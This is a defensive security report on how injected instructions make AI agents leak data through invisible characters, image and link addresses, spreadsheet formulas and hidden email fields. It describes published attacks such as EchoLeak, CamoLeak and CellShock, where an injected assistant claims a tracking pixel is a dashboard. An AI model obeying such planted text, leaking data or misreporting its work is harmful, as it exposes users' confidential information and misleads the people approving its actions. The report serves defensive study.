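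The Unicode Consortium began work on deceptive web addresses in 2004 and published Technical Standard 55 in September 2023 in response to Trojan Source. In July 2026, it still listed the standard's second version, from January 2024, as the latest. Technical Standard 39 changes every year along with the main standard. Its text changed little for version 18.0, but Constable announced "significant revisions" to the list of look-alike characters. A checking tool with an old copy of the list may miss pairs that a tool with a newer copy finds. Version 18.0 also has clearer rules on variation selectors. A program can conform to Unicode without applying either technical standard.

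### GlassWorm and the empty strings

Two large campaigns used invisible characters in early 2026. One got malicious code into real projects, and the other sent more than a million emails a day. Neither began with an injected drafting agent.

Security researchers use the name GlassWorm for a group of attackers and for their malicious software. *Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) reported in March that the group had hidden code in at least 151 GitHub repositories (project folders). The true number was probably higher, since owners had already deleted many affected repositories. The group seems to have made the changes between 3 and 9 March, and the same technique appeared on 12 March in two packages and a Visual Studio Code extension.

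Each altered file contained a pair of quotation marks that looked like an empty string but was full of invisible characters called variation selectors. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* puts the hidden content of one such string at 8 kilobytes, or several pages of code. In the group's earlier attacks, the hidden program fetched a second one that could steal passwords and access keys.

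Invisible characters can't run by themselves, however, so the attackers put a short piece of visible code beside the string to turn the characters back into a program and run it. A reviewer who knew JavaScript could have caught the attack without seeing the hidden characters, by asking why anyone would run a string that looked empty. But the surrounding changes gave reviewers little reason to ask, because they were new version numbers, small corrections and documentation edits, all in the style of the project. Makari suspects that an AI model wrote these changes, because nobody could easily write 151 of them by hand, but also thinks the attackers may have adapted earlier git commits.

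Makari probably overstates the problem in saying that virtually every editor and review page renders these characters as invisible. Leroy and Davis had already named Visual Studio Code as an editor that outlines variation selectors, and GitHub recommends it for inspecting hidden text. Makari and Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* both give the ranges of the variation selectors but describe them as private-use characters, which Unicode leaves free for anyone to define. A defender who searched only for private-use characters would not find them.

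Much of the campaign bypassed review. OpenSourceMalware connected GlassWorm to attacks that two other security firms had reported, and counted at least 433 affected repositories, packages and extensions. More than 200 of these were Python projects, where the malicious code was scrambled but visible. The attackers took over those developers' accounts, added their code to the latest genuine git commit and overwrote the project's history, keeping the original author's name and message. They opened no pull request, so reviewers had nothing to approve. According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier investigation found that the group had used stolen login details to spread. The hiding technique would work just as well in an agent's pull request, but we can't tell from GlassWorm how often a reviewer would approve one.

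### Tag characters in February's spam

Microsoft built a search rule, or signature, to find emails containing tag characters, because it expected some of them to hold instructions for AI assistants. The first version kept matching messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. After Microsoft excluded those, most of the remaining matches came from security tools and researchers. On 8 February 2026 the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February.

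Microsoft examined a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions, although the graph alone could have suggested a wave of prompt injection. The sampled messages were business loan offers from senders with names such as "digitalcapitalboost", who had put one invisible tag in the middle of words like "funding". A person still saw "funding", but a filter that searched for those seven letters in a row would not find them. Splitting the word could also confuse machine-learning filters, which break text into familiar fragments before classifying it.

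Recipients of these emails saw what the senders wanted them to see, and the tag characters were there to deceive the software. The sending almost stopped every weekend and dropped sharply after 15 May. These emails were one phase of a longer phishing campaign, which started without tag characters and continued after the senders stopped using them.

The trick doesn't seem to have worked well against Microsoft. Its email protection flagged over 99% of the messages by other means, such as the sender's reputation. It can also read the words from an image of the message, which leaves out anything invisible. The tags may even have made the emails easier to catch, since ordinary mail almost never contains them outside the three flags. An agent's draft almost never does either, so a tag character in a reply about delivery terms is reason enough to hold the message back.

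## Images and links that carry data out

A draft can leak data even if every character in it is visible, because a web address can hold more than the location of a page. Suppose Ruth's agent writes a link to supplier.example/terms?ref=485. The domain, supplier.example, identifies the server to contact, and the path, /terms, identifies a page on it. The query, after the question mark, holds extra details such as a search term or an order number. Opening the link sends the path and the query to the server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses people request. If 485 is the price in cents that Ruth's firm pays for a part, the server's owner can read it in the log. The page doesn't have to exist, since a server can log a request that it answers with an error.

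Images can carry data out without a click. A message can contain the picture itself or only an address from which the reader's program fetches it. Fetching a picture sends the same kind of request as opening a web page, so if the address contains data such as a price, the server receives that data as soon as the program tries to display the message. The server can send back a single grey pixel, which the reader is unlikely to notice.

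Senders of newsletters have long used such images, called tracking pixels, to learn who reads their mail. Microsoft's *Block or unblock automatic picture downloads in classic Outlook email messages* describes them as invisible images that can let a sender know you have read the email. Each recipient's copy has a slightly different address, so the request for the image identifies the reader. The address of an ordinary tracking pixel contains only a label the sender made up, but an attacker who controls the agent that writes the address can include anything the agent has read.

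### What sets off the request

Whether Ruth's approval can prevent the leak depends on what causes the request. If the program that shows her the draft also loads its images, the data is sent before she can reject the draft.

The person approving a draft may see no sign of the leak. *Silent Egress* (2026) reports tests of an agent system that automatically fetched previews of web addresses, which exposed it to injected instructions. Data left in about 89% of runs, while the answer on the screen looked harmless. Checks of the answer alone missed 95% of the successful attacks. A log of outgoing requests would have revealed leaks that the answer did not. The researchers also tried splitting the data across several requests. This would get past a filter that inspects each request separately, but it cut the leak rate by 73%. The tests ran on a local system, so the rates don't carry over to any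 particular product.

If Ruth's email program blocks remote images and the recipient's program loads them, no data leaves until she sends the draft. Her decision to send it then matters a great deal, partly because the message comes from her. Outlook for Mac doesn't load remote images by default, but Microsoft's *Automatically download pictures from the Internet in Outlook for Mac* describes a setting that loads them in messages from the reader's contacts, organisation and safe senders. If a customer has chosen that setting and has Ruth as a contact, Outlook would load an image in her message but not in one from a stranger.

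Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message, except when the recipient is the user. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, shows how an attacker could use that exception. Instructions planted in a file the user had uploaded led the agent to send the user a Teams message containing remote images. The image addresses contained links that would let anyone who had them download the user's files. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker's server. The attack worked in all five trials. The activity view showed the user that the agent had sent a message, but not what was in it.

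Other leaks need someone to click a link. Whoever writes a link can choose its visible text, which can even show a different address from the one the link opens. In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described a user who asked Slack's assistant for an access key stored in a private channel. A message that an attacker had posted in a public channel caused the assistant to reply with an error notice and a link for logging in again. Hovering over the link showed an unfamiliar domain, with the key in the query string. Slack judged PromptArmor's evidence insufficient.

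Such a link can send data out after the draft is committed and the recipient clicks it. But a reviewer who clicks the link in the draft to check where it goes sends the data herself. Ruth should hover over the link and read its address before she opens anything.

Link previews can make a link load without a click, as an image does. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a page as soon as its address appears in a message, to show its title and a small picture. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* points out that this makes the same kind of request as a click. The agent program OpenClaw was exposed to this in its default Telegram setup, although users could turn previews off. If an agent posts a draft in a chat for approval, the preview can therefore send the data out before the person has decided.

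None of this matters if the attacker is the recipient, as in Ruth's case, and can simply read the address in the message.

### Three leaks from AI assistants

In the best-documented leaks of this kind, the links and images appeared in an assistant's answer to its own user, which did not pass through a commit gate. An agent could put the same links and images in a draft, and the vendors' safeguards failed in ways that matter for drafts too.

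Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported in 2023 that ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing Chat could leak data by loading an image. Microsoft blocked such images in Bing Chat that May, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's mail and files, Rehberger used a link instead of an image. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* explains how instructions in an email or shared document made Copilot search for other emails without asking the user, then write their contents into a link in invisible tag characters. He showed that this attack could take sales figures and login codes.

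The user saw an ordinary-looking link and had to click it for the data to leave. Hovering over such a link shows that something is wrong with the address, but not what the hidden text says. Neither the search nor the link had an approval step.

Rehberger first reported the invisible characters on 17 January 2024, and Microsoft closed the report as low severity the next day. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in February and published it in late August. By then his examples no longer worked, and Copilot seemed to have stopped displaying links. Microsoft didn't answer his question about how it had fixed the problem.

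The next attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, needed no click. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack began with an email that addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, which was enough to get past Microsoft's injection filter. The email covered many office topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it when an employee asked about any of them. Copilot then put the most sensitive information available to it into the address of an image.

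Two more safeguards should have stopped that image. Copilot removed links and images that pointed outside the organisation, but it failed to recognise a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and had a service that fetched any address passed to it. The browser requested the image through Teams, which then sent a request containing the stolen data to the attacker's server.

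*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the user could have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image. Copilot didn't cite the attacker's email as a source, because the email contained an instruction not to. Copilot never asked for approval. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research. Ravia's title overstates how new the discovery was, given Rehberger's 2023 reports, but EchoLeak could take much more data because Copilot could search the user's mail, files and Teams chats.

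Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a similar weakness. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* demonstrates an attack in which the user asks for a summary of recent mail, and one unopened message contains planted instructions. The assistant copies text from the other emails into the address of the attacker's Google form and presents that address as an image. Google's forms can accept a submission through the address alone, so the browser submits the text when it tries to load the image. PromptArmor took the full text of several emails this way, and parts of more than forty in a single answer from the assistant.

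The user saw an answer containing an image, presumably a broken one, since a form doesn't return a picture, and had nothing to approve. Superhuman restricted where images could come from, but it allowed docs.google.com. PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and issued its first patch on Tuesday, and the two companies published the case on 12 January 2026.

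### Image proxies and content security policies

Many mail services load remote images through a proxy, a server that fetches the picture for the reader. Gmail began using one in December 2013, when it also started showing images automatically (Google, 2013). Google's *Turn images on or off in Gmail* says that senders can't use these images to learn a reader's location or set cookies, but can sometimes learn that the reader opened the message. An attacker who has planted data in an image's address needs none of these details, because the proxy still requests that address from the attacker's server and so delivers the data.

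GitHub's proxy is stricter. It fetches an image only if GitHub has already signed its exact address, so an agent can't make up an address with data in it. But Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, published in October 2025, describes how a researcher obtained a signed address for every letter and symbol in advance. Planted instructions then made GitHub's Copilot Chat load the images in an order that spelled out private code. GitHub stopped the assistant from displaying any images and reported the flaw fixed as of 14 August 2025.

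A web page can come with a content security policy, which lists the places from which the browser may load images and other material. The browser enforces it whatever the model writes. The policy can protect Ruth while she looks at a draft on that page, but it doesn't apply to her email. It also doesn't cover requests that the agent makes itself. Superhuman's assistant could open web pages to answer questions, and PromptArmor found that an attacker could use this to send data to any address, without the Google form.

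Reddy and Gujral expect a strict policy or a signed proxy to block a leak like EchoLeak, but they didn't test either defense, and CamoLeak got data past both. They also expect human approval to block it, but that would work only if the program asked for approval before loading the image.

### Why a trusted domain can still leak

A content security policy usually relies on an allowlist, a list of domains that a program may contact. An allowlist prevents leaks only if nothing on the listed domains passes data on to strangers. Large websites seldom meet that condition. Many let any customer, including an attacker, set up a form, a file store or a log. Others have a page that fetches any address a visitor supplies, or redirects the browser to it. The request still passes the allowlist check because it goes to an approved domain.

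Willison has collected several examples, and Varonis (2026) disclosed another, SearchLeak, in June. All the attacks in the table were researchers' demonstrations.

| Product | Disclosed | Allowed domain | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | June 2025 | a Teams domain | a service there fetched the attacker's address |
| Salesforce Agentforce | September 2025 | a domain whose registration had expired | the researchers registered it themselves |
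| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | webhook.site | the site lets anyone collect incoming requests |
| Superhuman | January 2026 | docs.google.com | a form stored the data |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Anthropic's own interface for developers | the agent uploaded files to the attacker's account |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak) | June 2026 | bing.com | image search fetched the attacker's address |

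A year after EchoLeak, SearchLeak exploited the same kind of gap in the same product. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which started a Copilot search. Microsoft's step for making images in the answer harmless ran only after Copilot had finished writing, and by then the browser had already requested the image. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) advises firms to treat any allowed domain that fetches addresses for its users as a possible way out for data. A firm with a short list of allowed domains can follow that advice, but it is much harder for Microsoft because its list for Copilot included whole families of domains with many services on each.

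OpenAI gives another reason not to rely on allowlists. People visit far more sites than any list can hold, so a strict list produces constant warnings, and users learn to click through them. ChatGPT instead checks the exact address. It loads a page or image automatically only if a separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that address on the public web. An address with Ruth's price added would almost certainly fail the check, and ChatGPT would then try another site or warn the user.

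The exact check would have stopped the Google form in Superhuman, because nobody had published an address containing the stolen emails. But it still allows smaller leaks. Rehberger notes that a website with 36 indexed pages could use one for each letter and digit, much as in CamoLeak, and that OpenAI acknowledges this. A related attack worked on Claude, which could open only addresses that the user had typed or that came from search results and pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul built a site whose links led Claude to spell out the user's name one letter at a time. The attack also revealed the user's city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it opens. These attacks are slow, so they are impractical for sending a whole mailbox but could send a login code of a few digits.

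### Showing the full address

The simplest defence is to show the reviewer each link's full address. That would have exposed the false login link in Slack, because the domain and the key were both readable in the address. It also works when the reviewer knows what the address should look like. A link to a firm's general conditions rarely needs a query string, so Ruth could reasonably question any draft where that link has one.

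Many honest addresses are harder to judge, because links to shared documents and parcel deliveries often end in long strings of letters and digits. If the data is in invisible characters, the reviewer can't see it unless the display marks them. The Google form would also have been hard to judge, because the domain was genuine and many firms use such forms every day.

According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. If Ruth were shown the information, she wouldn't have to decode an address to see that her supplier's price shouldn't be in it. To protect a draft in the same way, a mail program would have to check image addresses as well as links, and load no images until she had answered.

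## Formulas in spreadsheets and CSV files

A formula in a spreadsheet cell can also load an image from a web address, and the address can contain figures from the sheet. If an accountant types =B2*C2 into a cell, the cell displays only the product. The formula appears in a bar above the grid when someone selects the cell, so a reviewer looking over a finished sheet sees the text of only one formula at a time, alongside the results of perhaps a thousand.

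Most formulas do arithmetic or look something up in the workbook, but a few contact the internet. In Excel, WEBSERVICE fetches data from a web address, and IMAGE fetches a picture and displays it in the cell. Google Sheets also has IMAGE, and functions that import outside data, such as IMPORTDATA and IMPORTXML. All of these can send data out by including it in the web address they request, as remote images in an email can. HYPERLINK only makes a link, which sends nothing until someone clicks it.

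A formula can take a web address from another cell. Microsoft's *IMAGE function* recommends this when the address is longer than 255 characters. Anyone reading the formula then sees only a cell reference, such as F10, instead of the address.

Formulas also keep running after the commit. According to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*, three of the import functions check for new data every hour while the document is open, and they send a new request when the cell that supplies the address changes. A formula that a reviewer approved in March could therefore send out April's revenue as well.

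### Text that turns into a formula

A CSV file is plain text, with one line for each row and a comma between cells. Most business software can export one. The format has no way to mark a cell as a formula, so a spreadsheet program that opens the file treats any cell that starts with an equals sign as a formula.

CSV injection exploits this guess. An attacker types a formula into a web form, perhaps as a surname, and the website stores it as text. Later an employee exports the customer list and opens it in Excel, which reads the surname as a formula. MITRE's *CWE-1236*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists real cases that began in a contact form and in a name field, and cites a 2014 description of the problem.

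The formula might send out data from the sheet, exploit a flaw in the spreadsheet program or, if the user clicks through a warning, take over the computer. OWASP's *CSV Injection*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes security advice, notes that people tend to ignore such warnings when the file comes from their own website. Excel now blocks some of the worst outcomes. By default it doesn't launch other programs through Dynamic Data Exchange, an old technology for passing data between applications, according to Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents*. MITRE rates the likelihood of harm as low.

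An agent can cause this problem without prompt injection. Suppose a sales team asks an agent to collect the week's enquiries in a CSV file, and one enquirer has entered a company name that starts with an equals sign. The agent copies the name accurately, and the file then contains a formula. Strangers' text reaches spreadsheets in many ways, and PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* mentions customer databases, vendors' templates and tools that turn each incoming email into a row.

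A reviewer who opens the file in a text editor sees the formula as text, while one who opens it in Excel sees its result or a warning. If the formula runs, it sends the data out during the review.

### The "Add visualization" request

Claude for Excel is an Anthropic add-in that puts a chat panel beside the workbook and can edit its cells. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack the firm carried out on 18 November 2025, when the add-in was still in private testing.

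The user had a financial model with the company's revenue, costs and projections. To compare the company with its industry, the user copied growth statistics from an outside source into a second sheet. The copied material contained instructions hidden in blue text on a blue background. They led Claude to treat an address that the attacker controlled as an image service that could supply charts.

The user then asked Claude for a summary and a visualization. Claude asked for permission to edit the workbook, in a request labelled "Add visualization" that showed only that a range of cells would change, not the formula to be inserted. This matched what the user had asked for, so the user had no reason to refuse. After the user approved, Claude put an IMAGE formula in cell A57, with a summary of the confidential figures in the image's address. When Excel requested the image, the attacker's server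 logged the revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. The image was a single white pixel, but Claude told the user that A57 contained a professional financial dashboard.

Anyone who selected A57 afterwards could have read the formula, but the data had already leaked. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the image had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong and overwrote the formula with an ordinary Excel chart. The user then had a real chart and no sign of the leak.

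Excel can warn people before a workbook contacts an outside service, but it gave no warning here because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which the warning doesn't appear, including when the user has already marked the workbook as trusted. Excel normally disables WEBSERVICE in a workbook and shows a notice with an "Enable Content" button. Clicking the button also makes the workbook a trusted document, according to STIG Viewer's *WEBSERVICE Function Notification in Excel must be configured to disable all* (2026), which reproduces a rule from the US military's security guide. A user who clicks it to allow one harmless formula may therefore unintentionally prevent a warning about a later one.

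By October 2025, Anthropic had already listed IMAGE and WEBSERVICE among the functions that needed care, and had told users that they could approve all of Claude's actions. The user in PromptArmor's test approved the action without seeing what it was.

### Anthropic's new warning

After PromptArmor reported the attack, Anthropic added a warning for content that can contact the internet. When PromptArmor tested the warning on 24 November, it did not always appear. The firm suspects that a language model controls when it appears. Ordinary code that searches each formula for the names of network functions would be more reliable.

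The warning also did not show invisible characters, so an attacker could use them to hide the stolen figures in the address. PromptArmor suggests that the attacker could make the address more convincing by using a reputable site that redirects to the attacker's. It did not test this, and it would probably fail with IMAGE because, according to Microsoft's documentation, the function blocks redirected addresses.

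Anthropic had also made a more resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default. The attack still worked on the older Sonnet 4.5, which users could select.

As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* listed more than twenty functions that trigger a confirmation, including IMAGE, WEBSERVICE and the import functions. The list omitted HYPERLINK, which an attacker can use to send data if someone clicks the link. The December version had no list, but in it Anthropic promised a confirmation for any "risky operation" and a warning before Claude overwrites existing data. The overwrite warning might have appeared when Claude covered up the formula in PromptArmor's test, but few people would object to replacing a cell that looks blank.

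### Two products that did not ask

Ramp, a finance software company, has an online spreadsheet with an agent called Sheets AI. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes nearly the same attack on this agent, also using an IMAGE formula. Sheets AI inserted the formula without asking for approval, so the workflow had no commit gate. The user lost the same kind of data as in the attack on Claude for Excel, which had a gate. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, explaining that the report had arrived while it was changing its disclosure programme, and fixed the flaw on 16 March.

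OpenAI's ChatGPT for Google Sheets had an approval setting, but an attack bypassed it. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* (May 2026) describes a user who imports a data set with instructions hidden in white text and asks ChatGPT to help combine it with a financial model. The instructions led ChatGPT to run an external script with all the permissions the user had given the extension. The script ran without approval, even though the user had switched off automatic edits. It sent out the financial model, found a link in it to another workbook, and continued in this way until it had taken twelve workbooks. The sidebar's stop button did not halt a script that had already started.

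The same kind of script could cover the ChatGPT sidebar with a copy that the attacker controlled. An approval request in that sidebar would then be worthless, which is a strong reason to show approval requests on a display the agent can't write to.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May, received only an automatic reply despite two reminders, and published on 27 May. A member of OpenAI's security team then replied publicly that the company had overlooked the report because of a gap in its disclosure process. OpenAI had removed the model's ability to write code in Apps Script, Google's language for automating Sheets, and was reviewing similar features in its other products. This should stop the attack, but it also removes an automation feature that some users presumably wanted.

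OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* (July 2026 version) advises users to review formulas and changed cells before relying on them. It presents this as a precaution against the model's mistakes and doesn't mention prompt injection or functions that contact the internet. A user who followed this advice would review an IMAGE formula after it had sent a web request.

All three attacks were PromptArmor's own demonstrations, and the firm doesn't report how often they failed. The attacks show that the approval steps had gaps, but not how likely a real user was to lose data.

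### Escaping the first character

The usual defence against CSV injection is to escape each cell by adding characters that make the spreadsheet program treat it as text. OWASP advises exporters to put every cell in double quotation marks, add an apostrophe at the start and double any quotation marks inside. Checking only whether the attacker's text begins with an equals sign isn't enough, because plus, minus and at signs can also start a formula, and a comma or quotation mark in the middle of the text can start a new cell.

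MITRE rates escaping as only moderately effective, because spreadsheet programs differ. xxgreg (2021) reported to OWASP, in *Suggested CSV Injection mitigation does not survive saving and re-opening in Excel*, that Excel removes some of the protective characters when it saves a CSV file. If a colleague then opens the saved copy, the formula that the exporter had disabled could run.

Escaping also damages harmless data. As xxgreg notes, negative numbers need their minus sign. If the exporter escapes them, the spreadsheet treats them as text and may leave them out of a total. International phone numbers start with a plus sign, so escaping puts an apostrophe in front of them, which is still there when another program reads the file. An agent can avoid most of these problems by saving an Excel workbook instead of a CSV file, because a workbook records whether each cell contains text, a number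 or a formula. Neither escaping nor a workbook would have helped in the three attacks on AI products, because the agent wrote the formula or ran the script itself. Escaping every formula would also make an agent useless for building financial models.

### Showing the formula before it runs

If the approval request in Claude for Excel had included the formula, the user would have had a fair chance of noticing an unfamiliar address followed by their own revenue figures. The user has to see the formula before it enters the sheet, because Excel sends data to the address as soon as it calculates the cell. The approval request should also mark invisible characters and, where a formula takes its address from another cell, show what that cell contains.

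An agent building a budget may write several hundred formulas at once, and no reviewer will read them all. Highlighting only the network functions is more practical, but a product catalogue with a picture in every row would still produce hundreds of alerts. Developers may be tempted to ask for approval once and remember the answer. PromptArmor describes an add-on, GPT for Excel and Sheets, in which a single approval covers later edits in the same session.

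The first time someone adds IMAGE or one of four import functions to a spreadsheet in Google Sheets, a banner warns that formulas are trying to exchange data with outside parties. All of these functions stay blocked until an editor clicks "Allow access". The banner doesn't appear in that spreadsheet again, and withdrawing the permission requires going back to an earlier version of the file. If a firm's sheet already uses IMAGE to display its logo, an agent could add an attacker's image without causing a new warning. The banner also doesn't identify the formulas. In the forum thread *Warning*, a user of the budgeting service Tiller searched for the cause and only later realised that it was the IMAGE function. Software with editing rights can also grant the permission, as Poehnelt (2024) explains in *Google Sheets API*, so the permission doesn't prove that a person gave it.

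### Blocking network functions

An administrator can have Excel block these functions for everyone, and PromptArmor recommends restrictions of this kind. Cells that use IMAGE then show the error #BLOCKED! instead of the picture. This also affects legitimate uses. Microsoft suggests IMAGE for inventories, and ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, teaches its members to build a sheet that shows a person's photograph when the user chooses that person's name from a list. Blocking WEBSERVICE would also break any sheet that uses it to fetch exchange rates.

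A narrower rule would block much less legitimate work. The add-in could refuse to write network functions while still letting people type them. An accountant who wants photographs in a staff list would have to enter the image formula by hand, but the agent could still write ordinary arithmetic. The rule would have to cover scripts as well, which is roughly what OpenAI's fix did.

Google instead offers firms an allowlist, which it introduced in July 2024, giving data exfiltration as a reason (Google, 2024). By default, Sheets functions and Apps Script can contact any address. Once an administrator turns on the list, requests to any address that isn't on it return an error. Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets* therefore tells administrators to check the log of past requests first, so that they don't break their colleagues' work. The list can hold up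 to 1,000 entries and is available only in certain paid editions. An entry can be a single section of a website, so a firm can allow a page of exchange rates without allowing a form on the same domain that anyone could use to collect data.

Firms can also restrict the agent itself. OpenAI lets administrators switch off its add-in, but only for Excel and Google Sheets together. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can stop Claude from working with any workbook with a certain confidentiality label, though these may be the workbooks their finance staff most want help with. According to Anthropic's *Security, admin auditability, and analytics*, a firm can also send the add-in's full activity, including the inputs to each tool, to its own logs. An investigator could then find a malicious formula even after a chart had replaced it. The logs would also contain confidential figures, so the firm would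 have to protect them as carefully as the workbooks.

Anthropic mainly advises using Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets and avoiding vendors' files, downloaded templates and imported data. Following this advice would have prevented PromptArmor's attack, but it rules out much of what people want the product for. One of Anthropic's examples from June is copying line items from an invoice into a template, and most invoices come from outside the firm.

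## Recipients and other fields outside the main text

A mail program stores an email draft as a record with separate fields for the recipients, subject, body, attachments and so on. Ruth probably spends most of her review on the body, because it is usually the longest field and it is what she asked the agent to write. But other fields determine who receives the message and where replies go, so an attacker who can change those fields doesn't need to change the body.

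Agents increasingly fill in these fields too. Copilot Chat can now handle an email from the initial request through to sending, and Microsoft lists recipients among the details Copilot gathers before the user's "final review". According to Itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, which reproduces Microsoft's notice, the user can change the recipients at that point. However, the user has to spot a wrong recipient before they can correct it.

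### Where programs display each field

A blind copy (Bcc) goes to someone the other recipients can't see. Gmail and Outlook normally keep the Bcc box closed until the sender opens it, and Gmail collapses all the recipients into one line when the sender moves to the body. An agent's summary may also omit the blind copy, as in the test where Kodathala and colleagues got 15 language models to approve one.

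The reply-to field specifies where the recipient's mail program sends an answer. Compose windows usually have no box for it, but software that creates a message can set it. An attacker can use a false reply-to address to take over a conversation that Ruth started, and she may just think the other person is slow to answer.

Mail programs often display a recipient's name instead of the address. If Ruth knows two people called Daniel, or an attacker has written to her under a familiar name, an agent that fills in the address from a name can choose the wrong one. She would have to click or hover over the name to see which address it chose. An attachment appears as a file name, perhaps with a size or a small picture, and she has to open it to see the contents.

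Google Calendar lists an event's guests beside its details, but a mailing group can appear as a single guest until someone expands it. Every guest gets the description and the meeting link. In Google Docs, the sharing permissions are behind the Share button, so a person can read a whole document without learning that anyone with the link can edit it.

Payment forms usually show the amount and the payee's name, but often only part of a saved account number. A recurring payment also has a schedule. *PROVISO* (2026) includes a test case in which the user asks only to pay a price difference, but the agent tries to change the recipient of a recurring payment. If the change went through, the attacker would receive the later payments too.

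A code change has such fields too. Build settings control how the code becomes a finished program. Many are in files that appear in the diff, but GitHub collapses files that are very large or that it recognises as machine-generated. Other settings are on the hosting site's own pages. Git also records whether a file may run as a program, and GitHub shows a change to this permission as a pair of six-digit numbers beside the file name, which is easy to overlook. The author's name and email address appear in the list of commits, outside the diff, and whoever creates a commit can type in any name. A valid cryptographic signature is better evidence of who made it.

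### A draft with eleven fields

Suppose Ruth tells her agent to send Daniel Weber the revised order and copy in Amira from accounts. The preview in the agent's chat panel shows her only four of the draft's eleven fields: the recipient's name, the subject, the text and the name of the attachment.

| Field | Honest draft | In the preview | Harmful change that leaves the preview the same |
|---|---|---|---|
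| To | Daniel's address | name only | an attacker's address under Daniel's name |
| Cc | Amira | no | an outsider added, or Amira removed |
| Bcc | empty | no | an attacker's address |
| Reply-to | empty | no | an attacker's address |
| From | Ruth's account | no | the firm's accounts department |
| Subject | revised order | yes | none |
| Body | three sentences and a link | text only | a different address behind the link |
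| Attachment | the revised order | file name only | another file with the same name |
| Access to the linked folder | Daniel can view | no | anyone can edit |
| Sending time | now | no | after the order deadline |
| Quoted messages | Daniel's last email | no | an internal discussion of prices |

An attacker can therefore do harm through ten of the eleven fields without changing the preview. The eleventh, the subject, is safe only if the preview marks invisible and look-alike characters. The recipient, the body and the attachment are probably the most dangerous, because Ruth has some reason to think she has checked them. A missing value can also do harm. If Amira is removed from the recipients, she loses the chance to notice a wrong price, and a program that looks only for added recipients would miss her removal.

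Showing Ruth all eleven fields in full would expose most of these changes, but it would make the preview longer for every email. Most of the fields are normally empty or have their usual value, so the preview can stay short if it always shows the recipients' full addresses and ordinary code, not the agent, adds any other field with an unusual value.

### Altered bank details in Copilot's answers

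A field can also be wrong because the agent got its value from an attacker. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity presented an attack that changed a supplier's bank details in Microsoft 365 Copilot's answer. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* credits the demonstration to Tamir Ishay Sharbat. The attacker sends hidden instructions in an email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details, Copilot finds the email and gives the attacker's account number instead.

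Copilot's answer still cited the genuine files. Bargury said that the references pointed to valid information the victim had created and that nothing indicated another source (Schwartz, 2024, *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*). The references would have reassured an employee who only glanced at them, but opening the cited file and comparing the numbers should have revealed the change.

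This was a proof of concept. Lazzaro's *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’* (2024) notes that it was not evidence of hackers using Copilot this way. Copilot also gave an answer, not a draft, so the employee would still have had to make the payment. An agent that prepares payments could put the same false number directly into the account field. Zenity Labs' *Copilot Vulnerable to RCE* (2024) lists ten security mechanisms in Copilot, none of which stopped the attack as of 11 August 2024. It also describes continuing work with Microsoft on fixes.

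Microsoft has since added several defences. In July 2025, it described methods that help the model tell outside text from the user's instructions, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, and blocks on known exfiltration routes (Microsoft, 2025). The blocks wouldn't help against a false account number, because that attack doesn't move any data out. In July 2026, Microsoft announced that its email protection would quarantine messages identified as prompt injection, by default for eligible customers.

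Another new control, more directly relevant to the 2024 demonstration, lets an administrator stop Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation, including messages that arrived before the rule took effect. *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reports a test of the control in public preview and gives late January 2027 as the date for general release. Microsoft says the control is off by default.

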